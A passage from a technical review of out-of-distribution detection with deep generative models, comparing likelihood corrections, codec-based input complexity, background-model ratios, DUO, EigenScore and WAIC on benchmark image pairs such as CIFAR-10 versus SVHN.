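where m(x) is the compressed size of the image for the first method and minus the log-likelihood from a second model for the other. The weight λ controls the size of the correction. Kamkari and colleagues tried a range of weights on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and on FashionMNIST and MNIST, in both directions. Weights that helped on the pathological pairs did damage on the reverse ones.

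The bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for Glow suggest that one weight λ could work for both models, at least on average. Under the CIFAR-10 model, SVHN takes 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10, so the correction has to favour CIFAR-10 by more than that. Under the SVHN model, SVHN also takes fewer bits, which is the right order. The difference there is presumably at least 1.407 bits per dimension, because a model trained on house numbers shouldn't compress CIFAR-10 better than CIFAR-10's own model does. The correction still favours CIFAR-10, which is now the out-of-distribution set, so it has to stay smaller than this difference. Any λ that makes the correction worth between 1.075 and 1.407 bits per dimension would put the averages in the right order under both models. But that range may not leave much room for error, and two groups of scores can overlap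 heavily even when their averages are in the right order.

For their main results, Kamkari and colleagues used what they describe as the best values of λ, the weight on the complexity correction. The corrected method still reached only 0.771 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, where likelihood alone gets 0.987. Setting λ to zero gives plain likelihood, so they can't have picked the best λ separately for each test from a range that included zero. They conclude that such methods "overfit" to the pathological tests.

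That conclusion seems too strong for these two methods. On SVHN vs CIFAR-10, the complexity correction scores 0.993 in Li and colleagues' experiments but 0.771 in Kamkari and colleagues', and the likelihood ratio scores 0.979 and 0.302, respectively. The backbones and compressors differ, so the reverse failures may come from the implementation as much as from the methods themselves. The adaptive ratio's 0.347 is a clearer case, although it also comes from a single paper.

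### Is beating likelihood enough?

Li and colleagues think that a new detector should always do at least as well as likelihood, a property they call "incremental effectiveness on likelihood". They give ID images the higher scores and measure how well a score S separates the two groups by the gap between its averages:

$$\mathcal{G}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{id}}[S(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{ood}}[S(x)].$$

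The advantage over likelihood is then

$$\mathcal{A}(S) = \mathcal{G}(S) - \mathcal{G}(\log p_\theta),$$

and a detector is incrementally effective on a test if this is zero or more.

The aim is sensible, but the formula doesn't capture it. Take S to be twice the log-likelihood. On SVHN vs CIFAR-10 the likelihood gap is positive, so doubling the score doubles the gap, and S counts as an improvement even though it ranks every image exactly as likelihood does and has the same AUROC of 0.999. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN the gap is negative, so halving the log-likelihood would count as an improvement. A perfect detector whose scores run from 0 to 1 can never have a gap of more than 1. Likelihood gaps can run to thousands of bits per image, so the perfect detector would count as worse than likelihood wherever likelihood already works.

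Javid and colleagues avoid this problem when they analyse their own detector, DUO, by dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the ID scores. Multiplying every score by a positive constant then doesn't change the result. This measure can still conflict with AUROC, because a few extreme scores can dominate an average. If four ID images score 0, 0, 0 and 100 and four OOD images all score 1, the ID average is higher by 24, but an ID image outscores an OOD image only a quarter of the time.

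Li and colleagues also derive inequalities meant to show that their detector will always have a non-negative advantage. One part of Resultant replaces the VAE's standard Gaussian prior with a distribution fitted to the latent codes of the ID data. The derivation depends on the OOD codes lying further from the fitted distribution than from the Gaussian. Li and colleagues support this assumption with plots and measurements on particular datasets, but nobody can check it for OOD data that hasn't arrived yet.

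A simpler version of the test is to compare AUROCs on each pair. Resultant passes, matching or beating likelihood on all ten main tests and on 16 more with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID data. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

| OOD data | Likelihood | Resultant |
|---|---|---|
| Street scenes and other places (Places365) | 0.572 | 0.683 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.395 | 0.530 |
| Textures | 0.378 | 0.818 |
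| Images of one constant value | 0.0001 | 0.801 |
| Random noise | 0.718 | 0.993 |

On some of these pairs, a detector can beat likelihood and still perform poorly. Resultant scores well above likelihood on traffic signs but is still close to guessing. It also ranks a blank image as less anomalous than a CIFAR-10 photograph about one time in five. The part of Resultant that changes the prior, used alone, scores 0.396 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, which is better than likelihood's 0.249 but worse than guessing.

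Kamkari and colleagues' detector passes this test almost automatically. Its AUROC uses the best of all pairs of thresholds, and one pair sets the dimension threshold so low that it never flags anything, which leaves plain likelihood. In their ablation, which covers four tests with a flow and the same four with a diffusion model, the combined AUROC equals the better of the two separate AUROCs every time, to three decimal places:

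| Test (flow) | Likelihood | Intrinsic dimension | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST vs FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |

So the evaluation in effect uses whichever score works for the OOD data at hand. An operator has to choose both thresholds before seeing that data, but this needn't hurt detection much. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of ID images can set each threshold to flag 2.5% of them. The detector will then catch at least as many OOD images as the better score alone would at a false positive rate of 2.5%. The combination is therefore useful in both directions, but somewhat less so than the table suggests.

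### Are these pairs hard?

A person can tell a handwritten digit from a shoe at a glance. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, asked whether the datasets are also easy to separate mathematically. They were responding to Nalisnick and colleagues' suggestion that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. One dataset can have the same mean as another and a smaller variance in each direction without overlapping it, like a ball in the hole of a doughnut.

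A plane in the 784-dimensional space of pixels separates all the clothing in FashionMNIST from all the digits in MNIST, so the two datasets are linearly separable. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the best plane found misclassified about 18% and 15% of the images, respectively. But a neural network with a single hidden layer of three units correctly classified 99.1% of the SVHN images and 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 images. Its input was only 30 numbers describing each image along the directions in which the images vary most.

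These classifiers were trained on labelled examples of both datasets, which an unsupervised detector never gets. Their success shows that the datasets barely overlap, if at all, but not that a model of CIFAR-10 alone should be able to find the boundary between them.

The more relevant experiment used only the ID data. Just and Ghosal fitted a Gaussian to the training images, with a full covariance matrix to model how each pair of pixels varies together, and used its likelihood as the detector. They did the same with masked autoregressive flows (MAFs) and a block neural autoregressive flow (BNAF), which are normalizing flows built from fully connected layers instead of convolutions.

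| Model | FashionMNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with full covariance | 0.865 | 1.0 |
| Smaller MAF | 0.918 | 1.0 |
| Larger MAF | 0.735 | 1.0 |
| BNAF | 0.5 | Not run |
| Probabilistic PCA (a simplified Gaussian) | 0.958 | 1.0 |
| BNAF on 100 principal components | 0.991 | Not run |

Principal components are the directions in which the training images vary most, in descending order. Probabilistic PCA models the leading ones individually and treats the remaining variation as equal noise in every direction.

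A Gaussian can't generate anything resembling a photograph, but its likelihood separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly in this experiment. On the other pair, the larger MAF fits the data better than the Gaussian, with an average log-likelihood of 1,749 against 294 on FashionMNIST test images, but has a lower AUROC. These results agree with the evidence that convolutions cause much of the failure, since none of these models uses them.

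These results have a few limitations. Just and Ghosal computed their AUROCs by fitting a logistic regression to the likelihoods of ID and OOD images, which can reverse the sign of a score if that improves the fit. This doesn't seem to have mattered here, because wherever the AUROC is well above 0.5, the ID images also have the higher average likelihood. Just and Ghosal kept 100 components for FashionMNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10 without giving a rule for choosing these numbers. They also ran each pair in only one direction, so their results don't show whether the Gaussian would pass the reverse test.

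The Gaussian also separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN suspiciously well. Its average log-likelihood is 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and about −199,000 for SVHN images, so SVHN images must vary a lot in directions in which CIFAR-10 images hardly vary. A Gaussian represents only pixel averages and pairwise correlations, so it can't be recognising digits. It may well be detecting differences in how the two collections were photographed, shrunk or compressed.

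Still, the result makes a high score on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN weaker evidence that a detector works. The pair is hard for the likelihood of convolutional models, but the Gaussian, a much older and simpler method, solves it. Kamkari and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Javid and colleagues all leave the Gaussian out of their comparisons.

### What should count as out-of-distribution?

If the Gaussian does detect compression artefacts, whether it has succeeded depends on what the detector is for. It flags SVHN images, which do come from a different source, but it would be of little use to someone who wants to know when a photograph shows an unfamiliar object.

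Faruk Ahmed and Aaron Courville made this objection in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (2020). They argued that using a different dataset as the OOD data has little practical relevance, and that the differences worth detecting are those in meaning within a specified context. For a system that recognises objects, an example would be a new kind of object in an otherwise ordinary photograph. Under this definition, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is a poor test because the images differ in almost every way, not only in meaning.

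Li and colleagues also count differences in statistics, and they built Resultant with one part for each kind of difference. The broader definition has the advantage that nobody has to say in advance which differences matter, information that an unlabelled training set doesn't contain anyway. For example, you can't tell from a set of horse photographs whether a detector should flag a zebra, a drawing of a horse or a blurred horse.

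Yucen Lily Li and colleagues (2025) made a related criticism of classifier-based detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Some measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label, and others measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. A classifier that separates cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has the feature the classifier uses to recognise cats. Li and colleagues argue that generative models have fundamental limitations of their own, so abandoning labels does not solve the problem.

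The choice of definition affects how people build detectors as well as how they judge them. To choose which layer of DUO's diffusion model to use without OOD examples, Javid and colleagues rotate or flip the ID images and pick the layer that best separates the originals from the altered copies. An upside-down horse, which is statistically unusual but still a horse, thus serves as a stand-in for OOD data.

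Whether a result counts as an error can also depend on the definition of OOD. Just and Ghosal found that their best FashionMNIST model gave the digit 1 a higher likelihood than the other digits, because a 1 looks like a pair of trousers. Every 1 is OOD whether we define OOD by source or by meaning, but ranking it as the digit closest to clothing seems reasonable.

A detector can also legitimately score differently in the two directions because the datasets overlap. Javid and colleagues tested DUO on recordings of simulated robots. "Medium" recordings come from a moderately skilled controller, and "medium-replay" recordings are a mixture that includes similar behaviour. With medium recordings as the ID data, DUO detects medium-replay recordings with AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.991 on three robots. With the roles swapped, the AUROCs are between 0.513 and 0.579. A model of the mixture should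 treat the medium recordings as normal, so a low AUROC is appropriate here. A poor result in the reverse direction is evidence against a detector only when the ID data doesn't cover the OOD data.

### The best current results

In 2026, Javid and colleagues published a broad comparison covering every ordered pair of CelebA, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, so a detector can't get a high average by working in only one direction.

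DUO averages 0.897. The runner-up, with 0.838, is *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the uncertainty of a diffusion model. Many different clean images could have produced a given noisy image. EigenScore measures how much those possible images vary along the few directions in which they vary most, and flags inputs for which this variation is large.

DUO sums a reconstruction error and the sensitivity of one of the model's layers to small changes in the input. Javid and colleagues also report results for each alone.

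| A vs B | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | DUO | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
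| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.661 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Average | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 | 0.838 |

Reconstruction error has the same weakness as likelihood, with 0.148 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.993 on the reverse. Javid and colleagues explain this with a decomposition much like the one for entropy. Suppose a perfect denoiser for the ID data restores images from both datasets. The difference between its average error on OOD images and its average error on ID images has two parts:

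- how much harder OOD images are to restore than ID images when each dataset has its own ideal denoiser, which can be negative;
- the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD images, which is never negative.

SVHN's house numbers are smooth and easy to restore, so the first part is negative when SVHN is the OOD data. Javid and colleagues estimated both parts by training a separate denoiser on SVHN. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the extra error cancelled only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage from being easy to restore.

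This contradicts a claim by Shoushtari and colleagues that a model's denoising error is guaranteed to be larger on average for OOD data. Their derivation compares two denoisers on the same data and shows that the wrong denoiser does worse. A detector has to compare two sets of data under the same denoiser, so the difficulty of the images also matters. Javid and colleagues seem to be right about this, and the 0.148 is hard to explain otherwise.

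Sensitivity does much better on the pathological pairs without failing on the reverse ones, which was difficult with earlier corrections. It averages 0.92 over the two directions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and DUO averages 0.99.

The average of 0.897 is over all twelve tests, and the averages for individual ID datasets differ widely. The average over three tests is 1.000 with CelebA as the ID data, 0.995 with SVHN, 0.911 with CIFAR-10 and 0.680 with CIFAR-100. About two-thirds of DUO's lead over EigenScore comes from the three tests in which SVHN is the OOD dataset. On six of the other nine tests, the two detectors are within 0.02 of each other. The lead may also be smaller than it looks, since Shoushtari and colleagues themselves report an average of 0.869 for EigenScore.

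The weakest result is 0.544 on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA. Javid and colleagues used 500 ID and 500 OOD images per test, and a detector that guesses will often score between 0.48 and 0.52 on samples of that size. DUO therefore probably does slightly better than guessing here, but not by enough to be useful. This pair may be hard partly because CIFAR-100 has classes for men, women, boys, girls and babies, so faces aren't completely absent from it, though these are only five of its 100 classes.

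Reconstruction error alone would have scored 0.697 on this test. For CIFAR-100, DUO gives it a weight of only 0.318, which Javid and colleagues set using the rotated and flipped images. More weight on reconstruction error would have improved the result on CelebA but worsened it on SVHN, where sensitivity alone does better than the combination.

Javid and colleagues also ran a version of DUO that chooses its layer and noise levels using sample images from another dataset. Using CelebA samples for the CIFAR-100 model raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA from 0.544 to 0.769. They exclude this version from their main comparison because it uses OOD examples. The increase shows how much a detector can gain, even without retraining the model, when its designer knows what kind of OOD data to expect.

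Near-OOD data, which here means OOD datasets that contain photographs of objects, as the ID data does, is still difficult to detect. The DiffPath detector measures the path an image follows as a diffusion model gradually turns it into noise.

| A vs B | DUO | EigenScore | DiffPath |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | 0.952 | 0.899 | 0.993 |
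| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.657 | 0.642 | 0.475 |
| CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet | 0.855 | 0.755 | 0.995 |
| Average | 0.835 | 0.794 | 0.754 |

DUO and EigenScore clearly improve on the likelihood-based methods for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where Kamkari and colleagues' detector gets only about 0.56. The 0.657 for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 is much less encouraging.

DiffPath separates Tiny ImageNet from both CIFAR datasets almost perfectly but can't separate the CIFAR datasets from each other. This is odd because Tiny ImageNet isn't obviously more different from CIFAR-10 in content than CIFAR-100 is. However, Tiny ImageNet images have to be shrunk to 32×32, while CIFAR images are already that size, so DiffPath may be detecting the shrinking. All three detectors do better on Tiny ImageNet than on the other CIFAR dataset, so the shrinking may help all of them to some degree.

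Success on the standard pairs doesn't always carry over to a new ID dataset either. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, DDPM-OOD, the reconstruction method that uses a pre-trained encoder, has an AUROC of 0.944 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.992 on CelebA vs SVHN. When they replaced the ID data with a 64×64 version of ImageNet, its AUROC against SVHN was 0.208. DUO scored 0.952 on that pair and 0.813 when Textures was the OOD dataset.

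## What advantage do compression tools and auxiliary models give?

Most corrections to likelihood compare it with a second number for the same image. That number can come from a file compressor, from other trained models, or from extra training on the test image itself. Researchers disagree about which of these count as outside help.

### A compressor as a probability model

Generative models assign higher likelihoods to simpler images, and the size of a compressed file is an easily computed measure of simplicity. Serrà and colleagues measured log-likelihood and compressed size on twelve datasets. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the two had a correlation of −0.90 to −0.96. When the researchers averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, which makes the images steadily simpler, the likelihood rose.

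Their score, known as input complexity, subtracts the compressed size from the number of bits the model needs:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

L(x) is the length in bits of the compressed file, without its header. A higher score means a more anomalous image. Both terms are divided by the number of pixel values, which doesn't affect the ranking because all the images are the same size.

The codec (the program that compresses and restores the file) must be lossless, so that no two images share a file. By a standard result in coding theory, the Kraft inequality, the values $2^{-L(x)}$ for all possible images then add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as probabilities. Writing $q(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$ gives

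$$S(x) = \log_2 q(x) - \log_2 p(x) = \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

So the score is a likelihood ratio between an image model learned from the ID data and one fixed by the codec's design.

Here is an example with invented bit counts, for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and two imaginary codecs:

| Invented figures | Photograph of a horse | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Bits under the model | 10,500 | 7,500 |
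| Bits with codec A | 13,500 | 8,500 |
| Score with codec A | −3,000 | −1,000 |
| Bits with codec B | 17,000 | 15,000 |
| Score with codec B | −6,500 | −7,500 |

On likelihood alone, the horse looks more anomalous because it needs more bits. With codec A, the house number correctly gets the higher score. The model needs 3,000 fewer bits than codec A for the horse because it has learned what CIFAR-10 photographs look like. For the house number, the model can use little except the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which codec A also uses. With codec B, which compresses smooth images poorly, the horse gets the higher score again.

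Serrà and colleagues suggest that an operator could flag any image with a score above zero, since a positive score means the codec predicts the image better than the model does. That rule would flag neither image in this example.

### How much depends on the codec

Serrà and colleagues tried three codecs: PNG, which is old and very common, the more modern JPEG2000, and FLIF, which usually produced the smallest files. These are some of their AUROCs with Glow:

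| A vs B | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

They call the score parameter-free, but the user has to choose a codec, and on FashionMNIST vs MNIST that choice can change detection from chance level to almost perfect. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found a similar effect with a VAE, which scored 0.946 on that pair with PNG and 0.553 with JPEG2000.

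Anyone who picks a codec by looking at these scores is tuning on OOD data. A fairer rule is to compress each image with every codec and keep the smallest file. Serrà and colleagues tried this, and it made little difference because FLIF almost always produced the smallest file.

A change of codec can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Serrà and colleagues report that doubling the number of steps in each block of Glow raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.783 to 0.950, supposedly using PNG for both sizes. But in their comparison of codecs, the larger Glow scores 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF. The larger model's results on the other ten OOD datasets also match the FLIF figures exactly, so most of the gain probably came from the change of codec.

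Serrà and colleagues also used compressed size alone as a score, which shows how much the codec achieves without any model. The third column below reverses the sign of this score, so that it flags images with small files. The other two columns use a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD data | Likelihood | Small file size | Input complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.923 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.586 | 0.863 |
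| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

On SVHN, flagging every image that compresses well is nearly as good as the full method and needs no training. But it relies on knowing that the OOD images will be simpler, and it fails completely on noise. CelebA and traffic signs are better evidence for the method, because neither ingredient alone does much better than guessing on them, but the combination works well.

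The figures in the last column are somewhat too high, because Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training images as the ID group. Even CIFAR-10's test images have an AUROC of 0.618 when compared with these training images. A good part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may therefore come from recognising training images.

The correction can also be too strong. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues got an AUROC of 1 on random noise from likelihood alone, but 0.032 after subtracting the PNG size. They say this happens because a VAE's likelihoods are close together. The average negative log-likelihood per dimension is 4.12 for CIFAR-10 and 5.98 for noise, a gap of 1.86, compared with 5.33 for Glow. Noise is almost impossible to compress, so subtracting its file size easily cancels the smaller gap.

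The units may also be wrong. Xiao and colleagues label these values as bits per dimension, but any model needs an average of at least 8 bits per dimension to encode uniform noise over 256 pixel values. The VAE's figures are more plausible in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. If they subtracted a file size in bits from a likelihood in nats, the correction was about 1.44 times too strong.

Goodier and Campbell applied the idea to diffusion models in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023). A diffusion model's likelihood bound is a sum of terms for different amounts of noise, and they found that image complexity strongly affects the low-noise terms. Their detector uses a likelihood ratio to correct for this effect.

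### A background model

Ren and colleagues replaced the codec with a second trained model. They were trying to detect new kinds of bacteria from DNA, and found that their model's likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C letters in a sequence. That proportion varies widely between bacteria and can give a new bacterium a high likelihood for reasons unrelated to its characteristic patterns. Images have a similar problem. The log-likelihood from a model trained on FashionMNIST had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels.

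They treat every input as a background part and a semantic part, generated independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. The method then has three steps:

1. Train the main model on the ID data.
2. Alter the ID data by selecting each pixel with probability μ, the mutation rate, and giving the selected pixels random values. Train a background model with the same architecture on the result.
3. Score a test image by $\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$, where θ is the main model and θ₀ the background model. A low value means OOD.

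The alterations destroy shapes but should preserve the general statistics of the background. If both models predict the background equally well, its likelihood terms cancel, leaving $\log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$.

In practice the cancellation can only be rough. With μ = 0.3, a perfect background model would give a black pixel in a plain black area a probability of about 0.70, because 30% of the pixels in its training data are random. The main model can give the same pixel a probability close to 1.

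The method has another setting, λ, which controls the penalty on large weights in the background model. It does not scale the background term, which Ren and colleagues always subtract in full.

They never tuned these settings on the final test dataset. For FashionMNIST vs MNIST, they used letters from the NotMNIST dataset. They also tried altering 2% of the pixels in FashionMNIST images and treating the results as OOD instead of using NotMNIST.

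| Data used for tuning | Settings chosen | AUROC on FashionMNIST vs MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| NotMNIST letters | μ = 0.3, λ = 100 | 0.996 |
| Altered FashionMNIST images | μ = 0.1, λ = 100 | 0.958 |

When the detector is tuned without real OOD data, the share of image pairs it ranks wrongly rises from 0.4% to 4.2%. Ren and colleagues call the 4.2% result reasonable and conclude that the settings are easy to tune. However, the settings chosen on altered images score only 0.414 against NotMNIST, so a detector that recognises digits as OOD does worse than guessing on letters. The best of the nine combinations they tried scores 0.798 on NotMNIST.

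The greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 used for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN add no new images, since anyone can make them from the in-distribution data. But choosing them draws on outside knowledge, because Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown that such images are out-of-distribution for these models.

The bacteria experiment has the most realistic setup. Ren and colleagues trained on classes discovered before 2011, tuned on those discovered between 2011 and 2016, and tested on those discovered later. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. A laboratory would have older discoveries to tune on, so this seems a sensible way to use OOD data, although the detector is no longer strictly unsupervised.

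A background model also helps some backbones more than others. With a PixelCNN, the ratio reaches 0.931 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, but Xiao and colleagues got 0.265 with a VAE. They note that the ratio depends on how differently the two models predict individual pixels. A VAE encodes the whole image in a small latent code, which smooths out the background and weakens the contrast between the two models.

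### Re-fitting, summary statistics and ensembles

Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret for VAEs. For each test image, they keep the decoder fixed and train the encoder further on that image alone. The score is the resulting increase in log-likelihood. The increase should be smaller for an ID image than for an unfamiliar one, because a well-trained encoder should already be close to the best code for an ID image.

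Re-fitting only the encoder scores 0.988 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST and 0.875 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Re-fitting the decoder instead scores only 0.212 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, because a decoder can learn to reproduce almost any single image, whether in-distribution or OOD. The small latent code prevents this when only the encoder changes.

Likelihood regret needs no additional data, but it requires extra computation for every test image. Xiao and colleagues report that it takes less than 0.3 seconds per image, or up to 50 minutes for 10,000 images processed one after another. They consider this acceptable because a careful likelihood estimate for a VAE takes about as long.

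Kamkari and colleagues describe density-of-states estimation, by Morningstar and colleagues, as training an extra model on summary statistics of the data. If the log-likelihood were the only statistic, the method would resemble a typicality test. Serrà and colleagues tested something close to this by measuring how far an image's log-likelihood is from the average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this measure scores 0.845 on SVHN but 0.458 on CelebA, whose likelihoods are too similar to CIFAR-10's. Using several statistics gives the extra model more chances to detect a difference.

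WAIC, which Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed for this task in 2018, uses an ensemble of models trained separately on the same ID data. Li and colleagues give the score as

$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \text{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

with the mean and variance taken over the models. A low value means OOD. The idea is that the models agree about images like their training data and disagree about others.

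Any improvement on pathological pairs has to come mostly from the variance, since Nalisnick and colleagues found that averaging five Glows barely changed the gap. But subtracting a variance from a mean makes the ranking depend on the units. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the models give a CIFAR-10 image an average log-likelihood of −7,400 nats with a standard deviation of 20, and an SVHN image −5,200 with a standard deviation of 60. The scores are −7,800 and −8,800, so the SVHN image correctly looks more anomalous. Dividing every log-likelihood by 3,072 to get nats per dimension shrinks the variances by a factor of 3,072². The scores become −2.41 for the CIFAR-10 image and −1.69 for the SVHN image, which reverses the order.

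Results for WAIC vary widely. For CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Serrà and colleagues quote a score of 1.000 from Choi and colleagues, but Ren and colleagues got 0.146 from an ensemble of five PixelCNNs. Training four more models takes a lot of computation and doesn't reliably improve detection.

### Is any of this outside information?

These methods add quite different things to a single trained model:

| Method | Addition | Source of the addition |
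|---|---|---|
| Input complexity | A codec | General knowledge about images, built in by its designers |
| Background model | A second model, and twice the running time | ID data, with settings tuned on OOD data |
| Likelihood regret | Extra training for each test image | The test image |
| Density of states | A model of summary statistics | ID data and the first model |
| WAIC | Several more models | ID data |

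Kamkari and colleagues call their comparisons with input complexity and the background-model ratio "unfair" because their own detector uses only one trained flow. They mark both methods the same way in their results but classify them differently in their review of earlier work. There they count the codec used by input complexity as "outside help", along with class labels and OOD datasets, but group the background model with likelihood regret and density of states as "fully unsupervised" methods.

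The marks aren't consistent. In the main results, the reconstruction method has a mark and their version of Goodier and Campbell's diffusion ratio doesn't. In a later table with the same key, this is reversed.

Li and colleagues see no conflict between compression and unsupervised detection. They define an unsupervised detector as one based solely on unlabelled training data, and then build a compressor into Resultant. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation that splits an image into layers ordered by importance. They count how many layers an image needs before the reconstruction error falls below a limit set on the ID data, and compare this number, n, with a reference number for ID images, $n_{id}$:

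$$C(x) = \begin{cases} n/n_{id} & \text{if } n < n_{id} \\ (2n_{id} - n)/n_{id} & \text{if } n \ge n_{id} \end{cases}$$

If $n_{id}$ is 20, C(x) is 1 for an image that needs 20 layers, 0.4 for one that needs 8 and 0.5 for one that needs 30. Resultant rescales C(x) and adds it to its corrected likelihood, so images much simpler or much more complicated than the ID data look more anomalous. This adjustment treats unusually simple and unusually complicated images alike, whereas input complexity always adjusts in favour of complicated ones.

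The compressor helps much more on some dataset pairs than on others. Without it, Resultant does worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, but only falls from 0.992 to 0.897 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST. The compressor can't help when the OOD images are upside-down copies of the ID images, because flipping an image doesn't change how many layers it needs. Resultant then depends entirely on its other part, and scores 0.537 on CIFAR-10.

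There is a good case that a codec gives little unfair help. It has never processed the OOD test set, it uses no labels, and anyone can download it. It is built on knowledge about images, mainly that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but so is any convolutional network, including the flow Kamkari and colleagues use. If such knowledge counts as outside information, almost every detector in their comparison uses some.

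Unlike a convolutional layer, a codec gives a rough estimate of how probable an image is among images in general. A set of CIFAR-10 photographs can't directly provide that estimate, because it contains no examples of anything else. In this respect, a codec resembles a weak version of a model trained on outside images.

The ID data may give much of the same benefit, though. The local PixelCNN that Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh trained on CIFAR-10 works rather like a codec. The full model's average saving over it is largest for CIFAR-10, much smaller for CelebA and zero for SVHN, so the averages rank the ID data first without any outside tool. For this pair of models, at least, the main advantage of a codec would be not having to train a second network.

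Not every kind of data has a good codec. Serrà and colleagues expect suitable ones to exist for audio and text, but a detector for the robot recordings in Javid and colleagues' experiments, for example, would need something else. The background model applies to more kinds of data, as the bacteria experiment shows.

The objection to a second model trained on ID data seems weaker, because that model takes extra computation but adds no information beyond the first model's training set. Kamkari and colleagues themselves run an additional estimator on the training images to calibrate their dimension threshold, and their result on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN depends heavily on this step. Their estimator takes much less computation than a second flow, but it is the same kind of addition.

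Tuning is the more serious issue. Ren and colleagues call their method "completely unsupervised" and exclude methods that train on OOD inputs from their comparison. They evidently count only training on OOD inputs as supervision, but they choose μ and λ using NotMNIST, which also gives the detector information about OOD data.

Kamkari and colleagues gave the two baselines similar help by using the best weight for each correction. Finding that weight requires OOD data. They say Ren and colleagues tuned this weight, but they appear to have confused it with the penalty λ. Serrà and colleagues fix their weight at 1. This advantage, which the baselines' inventors did not propose, is harder to defend than access to a PNG compressor.

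## What advantage does training on outside images give?

A large collection of outside photographs can serve the same purpose as a codec much more effectively, and detectors use such collections in three ways. Some compare the ID model's likelihood with that of a model trained on general images. Others are trained to reject outside images, which stand in for outliers. A third group uses a single generative model, trained only on outside images.

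The first two uses can greatly improve detection. The third mainly saves training, and its best published results come from a backbone trained on one of the test datasets.

### Dividing out a general-image model

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow on a million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of 32×32 pictures. They then made a copy of the trained network and continued training it on the ID data. If $p_g$ is the general model's likelihood and $p_{in}$ the copy's, the score is

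$$S(x) = \log p_g(x) - \log p_{in}(x).$$

This is input complexity with a trained network in place of the codec.

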